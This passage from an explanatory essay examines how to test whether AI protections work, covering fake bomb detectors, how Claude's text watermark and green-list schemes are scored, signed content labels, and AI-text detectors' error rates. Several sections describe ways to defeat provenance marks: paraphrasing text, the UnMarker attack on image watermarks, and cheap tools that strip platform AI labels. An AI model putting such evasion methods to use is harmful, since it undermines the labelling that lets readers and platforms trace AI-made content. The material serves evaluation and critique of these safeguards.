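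Claims that a measure is enough can also be refuted, because one successful attack disproves them. An advertisement that says "this cloak stops AI from copying your style" is therefore easier to disprove than one that says "you need this cloak". A claim about a measured rate against a named threat is better still, as in the fuller version of the EssayGuard advertisement: "It misses 15 percent of essays that these three chatbots wrote from start to finish." That claim doesn't address whether a school needs EssayGuard, and anybody with the chatbots and the detector can check it.

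In the 2017 interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness*, Herley advised managers to try to describe the evidence that would convince them they were wrong. A manager who can't do this has a problem with the policy. This tests the reasons for a measure, and a measure adopted for bad reasons may still work, as Herley says of the password rules. In *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024), Böhme also thinks that nobody can guarantee the security of a large piece of software. He compares security tools to fishing nets, which always let some fish through but still help fishermen. He recommends looking for what the tools missed and improving them accordingly, which people can do only if they find out that something was missed.

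### Three ways for the evidence to be out of reach

Users of AI protections often don't find out whether a protection works, even when the claim they rely on can be tested. There are three common reasons, and more than one can apply to the same tool.

Sometimes the harm is rare or invisible. Herley gives the example of an attack that hits one user in a million each year. By the usual statistical conventions, a study would need about 47 million people in each group for a year to reliably show that a measure halves this risk. For a harm that hits one person in a hundred, about 4,700 in each group would be enough. A single user whose voice nobody clones this year learns almost nothing about whether her protection against voice cloning works. Other harms are common but leave no trace that the victim can see. Böhme describes Markup, a tool that Google introduced in 2018 so that Android users could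 crop pictures. In 2023, security researchers found that the cropped part stayed in the file. For five years, when someone cropped a card number out of a photograph before sharing it, the picture looked correctly cropped even though the number was still in the file.

Sometimes the vendor knows, or could easily find out, whether a protection works, but users have no way to check. For example, Anthropic offers detection of the watermark in Claude's text only to some businesses and eligible organisations, so an ordinary reader cannot look for the watermark in an article or measure how often the detector misses it. Test results can be restricted too, as when contracts prevented commercial deepfake detectors from being named alongside their scores.

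Sometimes a protection's success depends on what a third party does in private. An opt-out works if the company leaves the data out of its training, which happens on computers the user will never see. An image cloak has the same weakness, and even its maker can't tell whether it has worked. The university group behind a cloak can test it on the image generators in its own laboratory, but it can't watch a stranger train a new one on pictures from the web.

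These obstacles call for different remedies. If a harm is rare, researchers can stage it in a test or pool the experience of very many users. If only the vendor has the detector, it can give outsiders access, or a law can require it to. Neither approach helps much when the obstacle is an outside company's private training run, because somebody would need the power to inspect that company's records. A buyer who hears that a tool's effectiveness is "hard to measure" can reasonably ask which obstacle is the cause, because a vendor that controls the detector could choose to let outsiders test it.

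### The bomb detectors that detected nothing

Grigg quotes the computer scientist Gene Spafford on the problem of selling a box with a light that is supposed to come on whenever there is a unicorn in the room. Nobody can show that the box works, because there are no unicorns to test it with. Explosives detectors can be tested, yet James McCormick, a British businessman, sold thousands that couldn't detect anything.

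McCormick's ADE 651 was a plastic handgrip with a hinged antenna. It had no battery. The user's static electricity supposedly powered it, and cards supposedly tuned it to explosives, drugs or ivory. When the BBC took one of the cards to the University of Cambridge's Computer Laboratory, researchers found only the sort of anti-theft tag that shops use. McCormick had started from a novelty golf-ball finder that cost about $20. Iraq paid thousands of dollars for each device and tens of millions in all, and its police carried them at checkpoints across Baghdad.

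Bribery explains some of the sales, but many officers who used the device every day believed in it, partly because its antenna swung freely on a hinge. Like a dowsing rod, such an antenna responds to tilts of the hand too slight for the person holding it to notice. An officer who already suspected a driver could make the antenna swing towards the car without meaning to, and the device then seemed to confirm a hunch that might have been a good one.

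The rarity of bombs also helped hide the detector's failure. Suppose that one car in 10,000 carries a bomb and that the antenna swings at random towards one car in 100. Out of 10,000 cars, the police search about 100 and wave through 9,900, of which at least 9,899 are harmless, so they see thousands of correct all-clears. Some of the searches will turn up a gun or a can of fuel, which looks like success. A bomb that gets through explodes somewhere else, and the officer who let it pass may never learn that it came through his checkpoint.

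When people did see a failure, they could easily blame something other than the device. In November 2009 the New York Times reported that the general in charge of Iraq's bomb squads had challenged its reporter to use the device to find a grenade and a pistol in plain view in the general's office. It failed for the reporter and worked each time for a policeman, and the general concluded that the reporter needed more training. The policeman did have a skill the reporter lacked, but it was making the antenna point at something he could already see.

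In a blind trial, operators don't have that knowledge. Thailand's security forces had bought a similar rod, the GT200, from another British seller, and Thailand's best-known forensic scientist had vouched for it based on her staff's field experience. The government tested it in February 2010, after it had missed bombs in the south of the country. The testers hid explosive in one of four boxes, and operators who didn't know which one used the device to choose. They chose correctly in four of 20 attempts. Guessing would give five correct choices on average, and ten or more in only about one in 70 such trials. A device that was right nine times out of ten would average 18.

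The trial worked because it tested a claim the seller had to make, that the rod points at explosives, instead of whether the rods made people safer, which was very hard to tell at checkpoints. The testers didn't need to open the device or understand the physics. Any of the governments that bought these devices could have run the same test in an afternoon with four boxes before signing a contract.

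Britain banned exports of the ADE 651 to Iraq and Afghanistan in January 2010, and in 2013 a London court sentenced McCormick to ten years in prison for fraud. Iraqi police were still using the rods in July 2016, when a truck bomb killed about 300 people in Baghdad and the prime minister ordered the police to stop.

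## What a watermark or a signed label can show

Thailand's testers could expose the GT200 because they had the device. A watermark detector should be as easy to test. Someone could collect a hundred passages from a chatbot that watermarks its output and a hundred that people wrote, and see whether the detector can tell them apart. But Anthropic, which adopted a text watermark for Claude in August 2026, lets only approved organisations use its detector. Everybody else has to work out what a result would mean from how the watermark works and from tests on similar systems.

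### How a chatbot marks its own writing

A chatbot writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates how likely each possible next token is, then uses a random number to choose one. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". "Sugary" is very unlikely to come next, but "overcast" and "grey" are both likely, and readers will rarely care which one they get. A long answer contains hundreds of choices like this, and the watermark is a pattern in them.

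Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google has used in its Gemini chatbot since 2024. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, describe it as a tournament between candidate words:

1. The model draws several candidates for the next word at random. Likelier words come up more often, so it may draw the same word twice.
2. A formula gives each candidate a score, which depends on a secret key and on the last few words of the text. The scores look random to anyone without the key.
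3. The candidates compete, and those with higher scores advance until one is left. The model writes that word.

Suppose the model draws "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "windy", and the formula scores "overcast" highest, so "overcast" wins. After a different run of words, the formula might score "grey" highest, so the text doesn't fill up with "overcast". Adding rounds to the tournament increases the key's influence on which word wins.

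Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The players wouldn't notice a difference, but someone with a record of the moves could later work out where the numbers came from. A watermark detector similarly uses the key to recalculate the score of every word in a text. It then averages the scores, which are slightly higher on average in marked text than in other writing.

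Many Claude users feared that the watermark would make Claude's writing worse. Nemecek and colleagues tested SynthID-Text on two openly available models, which answered 500 questions with and without the watermark. The watermark changed the prose no more than running the same model twice did. On 364 programming problems, the watermark made no clear difference to one model's results, but the share of the other model's programs that worked fell from 63.8 to 60.7 percent. Google had earlier compared user ratings of nearly 20 million Gemini responses with and without the watermark and found no difference, but that test was not independent, and Google published only the overall result.

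The watermark can be added only where more than one word would do. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only right word is "Mathematica", so the key cannot affect the choice. Computer code has many such points. In the programming test, between 25 and 31 percent of the programs were character-for-character identical with and without the watermark.

### Counting green words

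The detection arithmetic is easier to follow in an older method, the green-list scheme. The previous word determines how the scheme splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the model favours green words as it writes (Tamim and Khan, 2026, *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*). If the lists are the same size, a person who has never seen them will use a green word about half the time, so a text with a much higher share of green words probably came from the model.

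How many more depends on the length of the text. In *n* words, chance alone gives *n*/2 green words on average. The standard deviation, which measures how far chance results typically stray from the average, is √*n*/2. The detector counts the green words, *g*, and works out how many standard deviations they are above the average:

z = (*g* − *n*/2) ÷ (√*n*/2)

In a text of 200 words, an average of 100 would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If 130 are green, z = 30 ÷ 7.07 = 4.24. In a text of 40 words, the average would be 20 and the standard deviation 3.16. If the same 65 percent are green, that is 26 words, and z = 6 ÷ 3.16 = 1.90.

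| Words in the text | Green words (65 percent) | z | Unmarked texts that would score this high by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26 | 1.90 | 1 in 25 |
| 100 | 65 | 3.00 | 1 in 570 |
| 200 | 130 | 4.24 | 1 in 75,000 |
| 400 | 260 | 6.00 | 1 in a billion |

Real writing repeats phrases, so these odds are only approximate. But the table shows why no watermark detector can do much with a tweet. Tamim and Khan set their detector to report a mark only when z was at least 4. A text in which 65 percent of the words are green needs about 178 words to reach that threshold. Doubling z at the same percentage takes four times as many words.

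A watermark is harder to detect when the marked text is mixed with other people's words. Suppose a journalist puts the 200-word passage into an article and writes the other 800 words herself. About 400 of hers will be green by chance, which makes 530 green words in 1,000. The average by chance is 500 and the standard deviation is 15.8, so z falls to 1.90, and a detector that scores the whole article will find nothing. Editing also weakens the watermark. If she uses only the passage but replaces 80 of its words, about 118 of the 200 will be green, and z falls to 2.55. In practice it would probably fall further, because changing a word also changes the lists for the next word.

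### What tests of text watermarks have found

Tamim and Khan tested three watermarks: the green-list scheme, a variant of it with one fixed list, and an open-source version of SynthID-Text. They made 30 marked texts of about 50 tokens with each. The detectors failed to confirm the mark in 70 percent of the green-list texts, 83 percent of the variant's texts and 80 percent of the SynthID-Text texts.

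These rates are much less surprising given the arithmetic above, since a 50-word text needs 40 green words to reach a z of 4 when the lists are of equal size. The SynthID detector can also return "uncertain", as it did for all 24 texts it failed to confirm, and that is often the appropriate result for a passage of 50 tokens. The sample was small, so the true rate for SynthID texts of this length could plausibly be from 63 to 91 percent. The result is a good reason not to check a single paragraph for a watermark, but it is weak evidence about a whole essay.

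Nemecek and colleagues tested longer passages with a SynthID detector set to wrongly flag 1 percent of unmarked texts. It found the mark in 39 percent of marked passages of 200 tokens and in 56 to 59 percent of those of 400 tokens, roughly a page. On computer code it did barely better than guessing. Yet Tamim and Khan cite an earlier evaluation in which a SynthID detector found 99.8 percent of unaltered marked texts. SynthID-Text's false negative rate therefore depends on the model, the length of the text and the settings, and Anthropic hasn't published the settings it uses for Claude. A trained detector may also do better than the simple average that Nemecek and colleagues used.

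Rewording hurts detection much more than short length does. Tamim and Khan had a small AI model paraphrase the marked texts, and kept only the paraphrases that stayed close to the original meaning. Of the 59 texts in which the detector had found the SynthID mark, it still found the mark in only one after paraphrasing. For the green-list scheme, it found the mark in none of 100. *VOW* (2026), which proposes a new way of checking watermarks, also found that none of the schemes it tested stayed reliably detectable after an AI had paraphrased the text. Anthropic likewise expects the mark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite.

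False positives are rarer but can do more harm. Tamim and Khan's SynthID detector reported a mark in 10 of 184 paraphrased texts that had no watermark, or 5.4 percent. One was a standard sentence from a typing test. The green-list detector made no such mistakes in 237 texts. The SynthID setup had a very narrow margin between "marked" and "unmarked". A company could choose a stricter threshold to reduce false positives, but it would miss more marked texts. OpenAI built a text watermark but decided not to release it. One concern it gave in 2024 was that even a low false positive rate would lead to many wrong accusations if enough people used the detector.

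### Signed labels

When Claude makes a file of a supported type, such as a PNG or JPEG picture, it attaches a signed C2PA note, or Content Credential, recording that Claude made or processed the file. Anyone can use the signature to check who issued the note and whether somebody has changed the note or the file since.

If a label's signature is valid, the company that holds the signing key almost certainly issued the label. The check isn't statistical, so length doesn't matter and there is no threshold to set. It doesn't need a secret detector, because any software that supports C2PA can read the label. Anthropic also provides a free checker.

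A signed label is hard to forge but easy to lose, because it is stored alongside the picture and isn't part of it. Anthropic lists converting a file to another format, saving it again and taking a screenshot among the ways a label disappears, and people do all of these every day without meaning to hide anything. A picture that has lost its label looks just like one that never had a label, and most genuine photographs never had one.

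The presence of Content Credentials doesn't mean that AI made a picture. Camera makers and photo-editing programs use the same standard to record where a picture came from, so a reader has to check what the label says. It may show that the picture came from a camera. Nemecek and colleagues also warn that editing a file can make its label and its watermark contradict each other.

### What follows from "mark found" and "no mark found"

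If an approved organisation finds Claude's watermark in an essay, that shows only that Claude was probably involved with the text at some point, according to Anthropic. It doesn't show whether Claude wrote the essay or heavily edited it, and somebody may have changed or added to the text since.

A watermark reflects who chose an essay's words, but a school may care more about who did the thinking. Translation is the hardest case for a teacher. If a pupil writes her own essay in Portuguese and asks Claude to translate it into English, the whole essay will be marked, because Claude chose every English word. If a classmate takes his argument and evidence from Claude but writes every sentence himself, his essay will have no mark.

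Many of the complaints in August were that a watermark could make a person's own work look AI-generated. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned press offices that using Claude to clean up, translate or format a human-drafted press release could leave an AI signature in it. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, reported that small businesses feared their work would look wholly AI-generated when they had used Claude for only part of it. Anthropic says light proofreading leaves very little of the mark, since nearly all the words are still the person's. That doesn't reassure someone who has had a press release translated, because Claude chooses the words of the translation.

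People can also add a watermark to something AI didn't make. TRAILS's 2023 article *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them* describes a study in which Soheil Feizi and his colleagues added watermarks to human-made pictures, causing detectors to flag them as AI-generated. The study is old and dealt with pictures, so it doesn't show that anyone can forge Claude's text watermark today. But a detected watermark is still only evidence that AI made something, and anyone who would gain from discrediting a genuine photograph has a reason to add one.

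"No mark found" establishes much less. Anthropic gives a list of ways in which Claude's text can lack a detectable mark:

- An older model wrote it before Anthropic added marking.
- Somebody heavily edited, paraphrased or translated it, or mixed it into other writing.
- The passage is very short.
- It came from a product or feature that doesn't support the mark.
- The developer changed certain settings on one of several older models.

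The text may also come from another company's AI. Each company has its own key, and Hugging Face's developer guide *Introducing SynthID Text* explains that every configuration of the watermark needs a detector trained for it. Checking a text against Claude's key can't show whether ChatGPT wrote it, and no shared service checks for every company's mark at once.

Suppose an editor thinks there is an even chance that a 200-token passage carries a particular mark. She has a detector like the one Nemecek and colleagues tested, which finds 39 percent of marked passages and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. If it finds the mark, the chance that the passage is marked rises from 50 percent to about 98 percent. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to 38 percent, so she learns much less. The 98 percent figure depends on her starting estimate. If only one passage in fifty were marked, fewer than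 half of the passages the detector flagged would actually be marked.

People are likely to read too much into a missing mark, as readers in Pennycook's experiments did with untagged headlines. In *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, Ziv (2026) argues that the marks may leave people worse off by giving them false confidence in content that appears genuine.

### The rush to remove Claude's watermark

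Anthropic announced the marks in a help article on 10 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026). It was preparing to meet the EU's new marking rules, and it applied the marks worldwide because it had no durable way to limit them to Europe. Some subscribers cancelled in protest. On 14 August it published a longer explanation, in which it said it would soon offer a way to check text for the watermark.

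By then, tools to remove the watermark were available. Guillaume Meyer, an entrepreneur in Paris, wrote the first version of the best-known one in about five hours. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) reported that it had more than 4,500 "stars" on 13 August. Stars are bookmarks on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *Anthropic’s AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it had more than 14,000 six days later, and that US searches for "AI watermark remover" had risen 60 percent in a week. Meyer said he supported attributing content to its source but objected to a mark that treats authorship as all or nothing.

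The stars showed how much interest the tools attracted, not whether they worked. Anthropic hadn't released a detector, so neither the makers nor the users could check whether the watermark was still there. SC Media reported that many of the tools dealt only with file notes and hidden characters. Claude's text watermark has no hidden characters, so such a tool can run without errors, report that it has cleaned the text, and leave the watermark intact. Meyer acknowledged that his tool couldn't yet do the harder part, and he didn't guarantee that the mark would be gone.

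Like the illustrator with her cloak, the people downloading removers therefore couldn't tell whether the tool had worked, because marked and unmarked text read alike to them. They would have learned nothing about the watermark by pasting the result into an ordinary AI detector, because those detectors look for typical AI phrasing and don't have Anthropic's key. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that without the key nobody knows which words carry the mark, so a remover would have to change a great many of them and might well make the text worse. The user could still never find out whether the watermark was gone.

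### Why the detector is closed, and what that costs

Stellman (2026) noted in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* on 20 November that most people still couldn't test a text for Claude's watermark, more than three months after the announcement. Anthropic calls the current arrangement a private preview and says it plans to widen access over time.

Anthropic has a security reason for keeping its watermark detector closed. If anyone could query it without limit, people trying to remove the watermark could test their tools on it until they succeeded. The key is even more sensitive, because someone who had it could add the watermark to text that a person wrote.

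It also keeps everyone else from running that test. A school can apply for access to the detector, but a pupil whom the school accuses because of a watermark isn't eligible, so she can't run her own drafts through it to see whether it makes mistakes. Nemecek and colleagues point out that the company will set the detector's threshold, decide who may use it and settle disputes about its results. A fair hearing would need the rate at which the deployed system flags text that a person wrote and Claude then edited, but nobody has published it.

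Nemecek and colleagues sorted the arguments about Claude's watermark by what it would take to settle them. Anyone can check Anthropic's statement that the text contains no hidden characters, and it has held up. Anthropic could settle whether the watermark affects Claude's quality by releasing matched answers with and without it. But outsiders cannot test its assurance that nobody can trace the mark to a particular customer. A company that secretly used a different key for each customer could identify the source of a text by finding which key matched, and the text would look the same to everyone else. Anthropic says it does not do this, and there is no evidence that it does. Only an auditor with access to the keys could check Anthropic's denial.

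The security argument justifies keeping the key secret and limiting how often people can use the detector, but it doesn't require closing the detector to the public. Google and OpenAI already let people check pictures for SynthID. Researchers have designed text watermarks that anyone can verify, but not forge, with a public key. With VOW, another design, a positive result shows that the text is consistent with a key the company has already committed to, so readers don't have to take the company's word for it. These designs would let people test how well a mark works on text that nobody has paraphrased, but they wouldn't make the mark survive paraphrasing.

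### Marks on pictures, and whether platforms act on them

Closing the detector wouldn't have stopped UnMarker, a program that University of Waterloo researchers presented at a leading security conference in 2025. It removes watermarks from AI pictures without access to the detector and without knowing how the watermark works or whether the picture has one. In the researchers' tests, it succeeded more than half the time on pictures from several AI models, including pictures marked with Google's SynthID and Meta's Stable Signature.

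The university announced the result under the headline *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*, which overstates it. The attack works on more than half of pictures but leaves some of them marked. For a newspaper checking a single picture from a hostile source, that success rate makes "no mark found" almost worthless. Watermarks can still help a platform that wants to label most of the AI pictures its users upload, because few of those users will ever run a program like UnMarker.

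Even a mark that survives is useful only if somebody looks for it. China's labelling rules apply to platforms as well as to AI companies. For *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险* (Yin 尹, 2026), an investigation for the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily, reporters made several sets of AI pictures of handmade jewellery and posted them on social platforms without declaring that AI had made them. Every platform labelled the pictures as AI-generated within ten minutes.

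The reporters then bought two label-removing tools on a second-hand marketplace, where such tools mostly cost between 1 and 10 yuan, and subscribed to an app that did the same. When they processed the pictures and posted them again, the labels didn't appear, even on a picture that had originally carried a visible "AI-generated" mark. The invented jewellery brand soon had a few followers, and one of them asked how to buy the earrings.

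Experts told the newspaper that platforms rely on quick checks because examining every upload thoroughly would use too much computing power and slow down posting. One of them thought that a proper hidden watermark would have survived the tools. If so, some pictures could still have carried a mark while the platforms showed viewers nothing. This was a small test by one newspaper, but it showed something that laboratory results don't cover, which is that a watermark's effectiveness depends on what the platform does with an uploaded picture as well as on how robust the watermark's design is. The Chinese rules forbid both supplying and using such tools, but the tools were still cheap and easy to find.

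Some people who use AI, however, have nothing to hide. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India between late 2023 and mid-2024 about the use of AI in political messages. Many of the interviewees in India who made such messages wanted the AI to be obvious. One political consultant deliberately made a candidate's picture look cartoonish because he wanted to get a message across and didn't need anyone to think the picture was real. The founder of an AI company decided to put a visible watermark on his work after a deepfake of a film actress caused a national scandal. Others feared arrest or losing a reputation they had spent years building.

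Daepp and colleagues concluded that if AI tools include visible marks by default, many creators will choose to keep them. They inferred this from interviews in which all the creators were in India, and nobody has measured what share would keep the marks. The conclusion also wouldn't apply to the anonymous troll groups and foreign operators they describe, who have no reputation to lose and little fear of the local police. But it fits what Klyman and DiResta, Farid and Tobac say about friction, and it adds that some creators keep a mark because it protects them, not only because removing it is a nuisance.

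If the conclusion is right, the companies' choice of default matters a good deal. Ordinary viewers can also see visible marks without a detector. But in August 2026 Google announced that users could now remove the visible mark from pictures, videos and music made with several of its models, according to a Forbes report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Criticized For Adding Watermarks to Text that Claude Generates* (2026).

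## AI detectors and the meaning of an accuracy figure

An AI detector needs no secret key and isn't limited to one company's models. A teacher can paste in an essay and get a verdict within seconds. But that verdict is an educated guess based only on the words, so a buyer needs to know how often the detector is wrong.

Early text detectors measured how predictable a passage was. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so these detectors used a language model to estimate the likelihood of each word and classified prose with few unlikely words as machine-made. The method can misfire on well-known text. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, explained in NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) that text from a language model's own training data is unusually predictable to that model. That may be why one detector gave a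 98.7 percent confidence score in late 2022 that a machine had written a passage from a book that the science blogger Janelle Shane published in 2019.

The consultant Markus Brinsa reports in *Moby-Dick Failed the AI Test or the Test Failed Moby-Dick* (2026) that GPTZero stopped relying on predictability in autumn 2023, and that three leading commercial detectors, Pangram, Originality and GPTZero, now use models trained on large numbers of texts labelled "human" or "AI". Pangram also generates AI versions of human documents, with the same topic and structure, so that its model doesn't learn to treat certain subjects as typical of AI. The drawback of such models is that even their developers can't easily explain why the model flagged a particular passage.

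Most detectors for pictures and sound are trained on real and fake photographs or recordings. They pick up traces such as odd textures in a picture or irregular frequencies in a cloned voice. Whatever the material, the detector calculates a score, and its maker chooses a threshold above which the product reports "AI". Raising the threshold means that fewer honest people are wrongly flagged, but more fakes get through.

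### One figure, two kinds of mistake

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. It doesn't show what share of the flagged essays were written by people. For example, a school might have 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, and a detector that catches 90 of those 100. If the detector's false positive rate is 1 percent, it also flags 9 of the 900 human-written essays, so 9 of the 99 flagged essays were written by people. If the rate is 10 percent, it flags 90 human-written essays, which make up half of the 180 flagged.

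| | Detector with 1 percent false positives | Detector with 10 percent false positives | Tool that never flags anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI essays caught, of 100 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Honest essays flagged, of 900 | 9 | 90 | 0 |
| Innocent share of flagged essays | 9 percent | 50 percent | (no flags) |
| Accuracy | 98.1 percent | 90 percent | 90 percent |

The detector that wrongly flags 90 honest essays has exactly the same accuracy as a tool that does nothing. The false positive rate or the false negative rate is just as misleading on its own. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) points out in *Pangram is not an oracle* that a tool can avoid all false positives by labelling every text human, and all false negatives by labelling every text AI.

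Flags become less reliable as cheating becomes rarer. If AI wrote only 20 of the 1,000 essays, the better detector would catch 18 and flag about 10 honest ones, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong. Pangram, which sells a detector, has used this argument against its competitor Originality. The *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) measured Originality's false positive rate at 9.24 percent and concluded that where AI text is still rare, most of the documents that such a tool flags will be human-written.

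A pupil's risk of being falsely flagged grows with each essay. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, an honest pupil who hands in 20 essays a year has an 18 percent chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a pupil whose style resembles a chatbot's is more likely than classmates to be flagged each time. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* found in real data that false positive rates were higher per applicant than per essay, since each applicant had sent in several.

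Pangram claims to make only one false accusation in 24,000 cases. If that rate holds for the school's essays, the school would almost never see an honest essay flagged, and a flag would be close to proof. Bender objects that Pangram's published case studies each report only one kind of error. Pangram reports in one that the product missed 2 of 1,000 texts by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and in another that it flagged none of 25,996 human essays by school pupils. Both studies concern version 4 of the product, so a reader can combine them, but the misses were measured on unedited chatbot text and the false alarms on school essays. Bender also finds the score of zero false alarms suspicious, because perfect scores often come from faulty tests, such as ones using material the detector had already seen in training.

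Even a properly measured false positive rate of zero does not prove that a detector never flags human writing. A detector that wrongly flags 1 human text in 100 still has about a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes on 300 of them. As a rule of thumb, if a detector makes no errors on *n* texts, its true error rate is probably below 3/*n*. For 25,996 essays, that limit is about 1 in 8,700, which is impressive but applies only to similar essays.

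### Deciding first how many false accusations to accept

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) is one of the most useful independent comparisons of AI detectors. The paper compares Pangram, Originality, GPTZero and RoBERTa, an older detector that anyone can download. The two University of Chicago researchers declared no financial or personal conflicts of interest. Their 1,992 passages covered news, blogs, consumer reviews, novels, restaurant reviews and résumés, and matched verified human writing with text from four AI models of the time.

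The detectors differed widely in accuracy. On passages of medium length or longer, Pangram made almost no errors of either kind, whichever AI model had written the text. Its error rates rose slightly on short passages, but it still performed surprisingly well below 50 words. It also caught AI text that had been reworked by StealthGPT, a "humanizer" program that rewrites AI text so that detectors will miss it. Originality and GPTZero came next. GPTZero was better at avoiding false accusations, while Originality was better at giving AI passages higher scores than human ones, but neither was suitable for very short texts, and humanizers could fool both. Jabarian and Imas considered RoBERTa unsuitable for any decision with serious consequences. Pangram also cost the least per correctly flagged passage, at about half the cost of Originality and little more than a third of GPTZero's.

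Comparing detectors as they come out of the box is slightly unfair, because each maker has chosen its own threshold. A cautious maker's product will have fewer false positives and more misses than an equally good product from a bolder maker. To get around this, Jabarian and Imas propose a "policy cap", which works in three steps:

1. The buyer decides what false positive rate is tolerable, such as 0.5 percent.
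2. The tester runs each detector on human texts and raises its threshold until it flags no more than that share of them.
3. The tester then measures how much AI text each detector still catches.

Suppose a school decides that a detector may wrongly flag at most 0.5 percent of human-written essays. It tests each detector on 1,000 essays it knows pupils wrote, and adjusts the detector to flag no more than five. To use invented figures, one detector might still catch 95 percent of AI essays and another only 40 percent, even if both makers advertise 98 percent accuracy. In the real comparison, Pangram was the only detector that could meet the 0.5 percent cap and still detect AI text well.

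The cap on false flags leaves the moral decision to the head teacher, who should make it. She can judge whether four or five false flags among 900 honest essays are too many, even if she can't judge a detector threshold of 0.73. If they are too many, she needs a stricter cap and a bigger test, since it takes about 3,000 human texts with no errors to be reasonably sure that the false-flag rate is below 0.1 percent.

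But a cap holds only for writing like the writing in the test. None of the six genres tested was a school essay, and the AI models were from 2025.

### The disputes of 2026

In October 2026 the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing for a short story. Vauhini Vara wrote in The Atlantic that the AI detector Pangram had flagged almost all of it as AI-generated, and Kundizeza replied that the story was entirely his own work. According to The Week's *Pangram* (2026), the tool had also labelled one of that year's winning stories in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize as wholly AI-written, and publishers rely on it to vet manuscripts.

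A detector alone can't settle a dispute over whether AI wrote a prize entry. Suppose AI wrote 10 of a prize's 1,000 entries and a detector catches 9 of them. If its false positive rate is 1 in 24,000, there is only about a 4 percent chance that it will flag any honest entry. If the rate is 1 in 100, it will flag about 10 honest writers along with the 9 dishonest ones. People who disagree about a flagged entry may just be assuming different false positive rates. The relevant rate is the one for literary fiction by writers like those who entered, which can't be found from an average over many kinds of text.

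Pangram published an article headlined "AI is Writing Prize-Winning Fiction". Bender points out that the only support for the headline is Pangram's own scores, which makes the evidence circular. She also sees the accusations as part of a long history in which Black authors have had to meet impossible standards to be believed.

The essayist Freddie deBoer (2026) tested Pangram on his own writing after a reader accused him of using AI. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, he reports that it rated a passage of about 300 words as 100 percent AI, but rated the whole essay of about 5,000 words, including that passage, as 100 percent human. Both ratings came with high confidence. When he split the passage up, Pangram rated pieces of it as human too. He also noticed that many people take "100% AI" to mean that Pangram is certain, although the figure is supposed to be the share of the text that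 AI wrote.

Brinsa divided all of *Moby-Dick*, published in 1851, into blocks and ran them through Pangram, which classified 44 percent of the book as AI-written. He stresses that the figure depends on how he divided the book. The novel's fame doesn't obviously explain the result, because Pangram doesn't work by measuring predictability, and human books in its training data should help it recognise human prose.

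Neither experiment gives an error rate, because deBoer was looking for contradictions and Brinsa tested one very unusual book. But deBoer's results can't all be right, so a "high confidence" label on a single passage deserves less trust than an average accuracy over thousands of texts would suggest.

Detectors also affect writers whom nobody has formally accused. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter, told NPR that she had given up em dashes and certain words after a prospective client's detectors flagged her work. The journalist Alex Kirshner wrote in Slate that he checks everything in Pangram before publication and has rewritten his own sentences to pass its check. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors but thinks that some could help overwhelmed editors who check the findings. He says a suspicious submission "should end in rejection,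 not an accusation". Rejecting without accusing reduces the harm of a false positive, but an honest writer still loses the sale and may never learn why.

### Why a detector passes one test and fails another

Much of AI detectors' bad reputation dates from 2023. Scientific American's *Tech Companies' New Favorite Solution for the AI Content Crisis Isn't Enough* reported that year on a test of 12 tools by Debora Weber-Wulff and her colleagues, in which even the best tools were less than 80 percent accurate at identifying AI text. Liang and colleagues found the same year that detectors often mistook non-native speakers' English for AI writing.

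Those findings no longer describe the best products, but they still describe many tools. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 freely available research detectors on academic documents that non-native speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022. The false positive rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent on the same documents. Four detectors that rely on word statistics flagged nearly everything, while one called Binoculars flagged almost nothing.

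The three researchers then compared the documents with versions that native-speaking editors had corrected by hand. The corrections cut one detector's false positive rate from 16.7 to 7.6 percent and raised another's from 25.2 to 31.6 percent. Neither the writers nor the content had changed, so the detectors were reacting to style. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the documents, and the study included no commercial detectors. The detector company Pangram reports no false positives in its own test on essays by pupils still learning English.

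Pooling studies doesn't give one answer either. MercoPress' *New Research Raises Questions About the Accuracy of AI Detection Tools* (2026) describes a review of 90 studies, published in the journal *Discover Education* on 17 October, which found false positives, problems with language differences and results that varied considerably between detectors. The studies date from 2020 to 2026, so they cover both tools from before ChatGPT and tools on sale now. The MercoPress article also links to ZeroGPT, which sells a detector.

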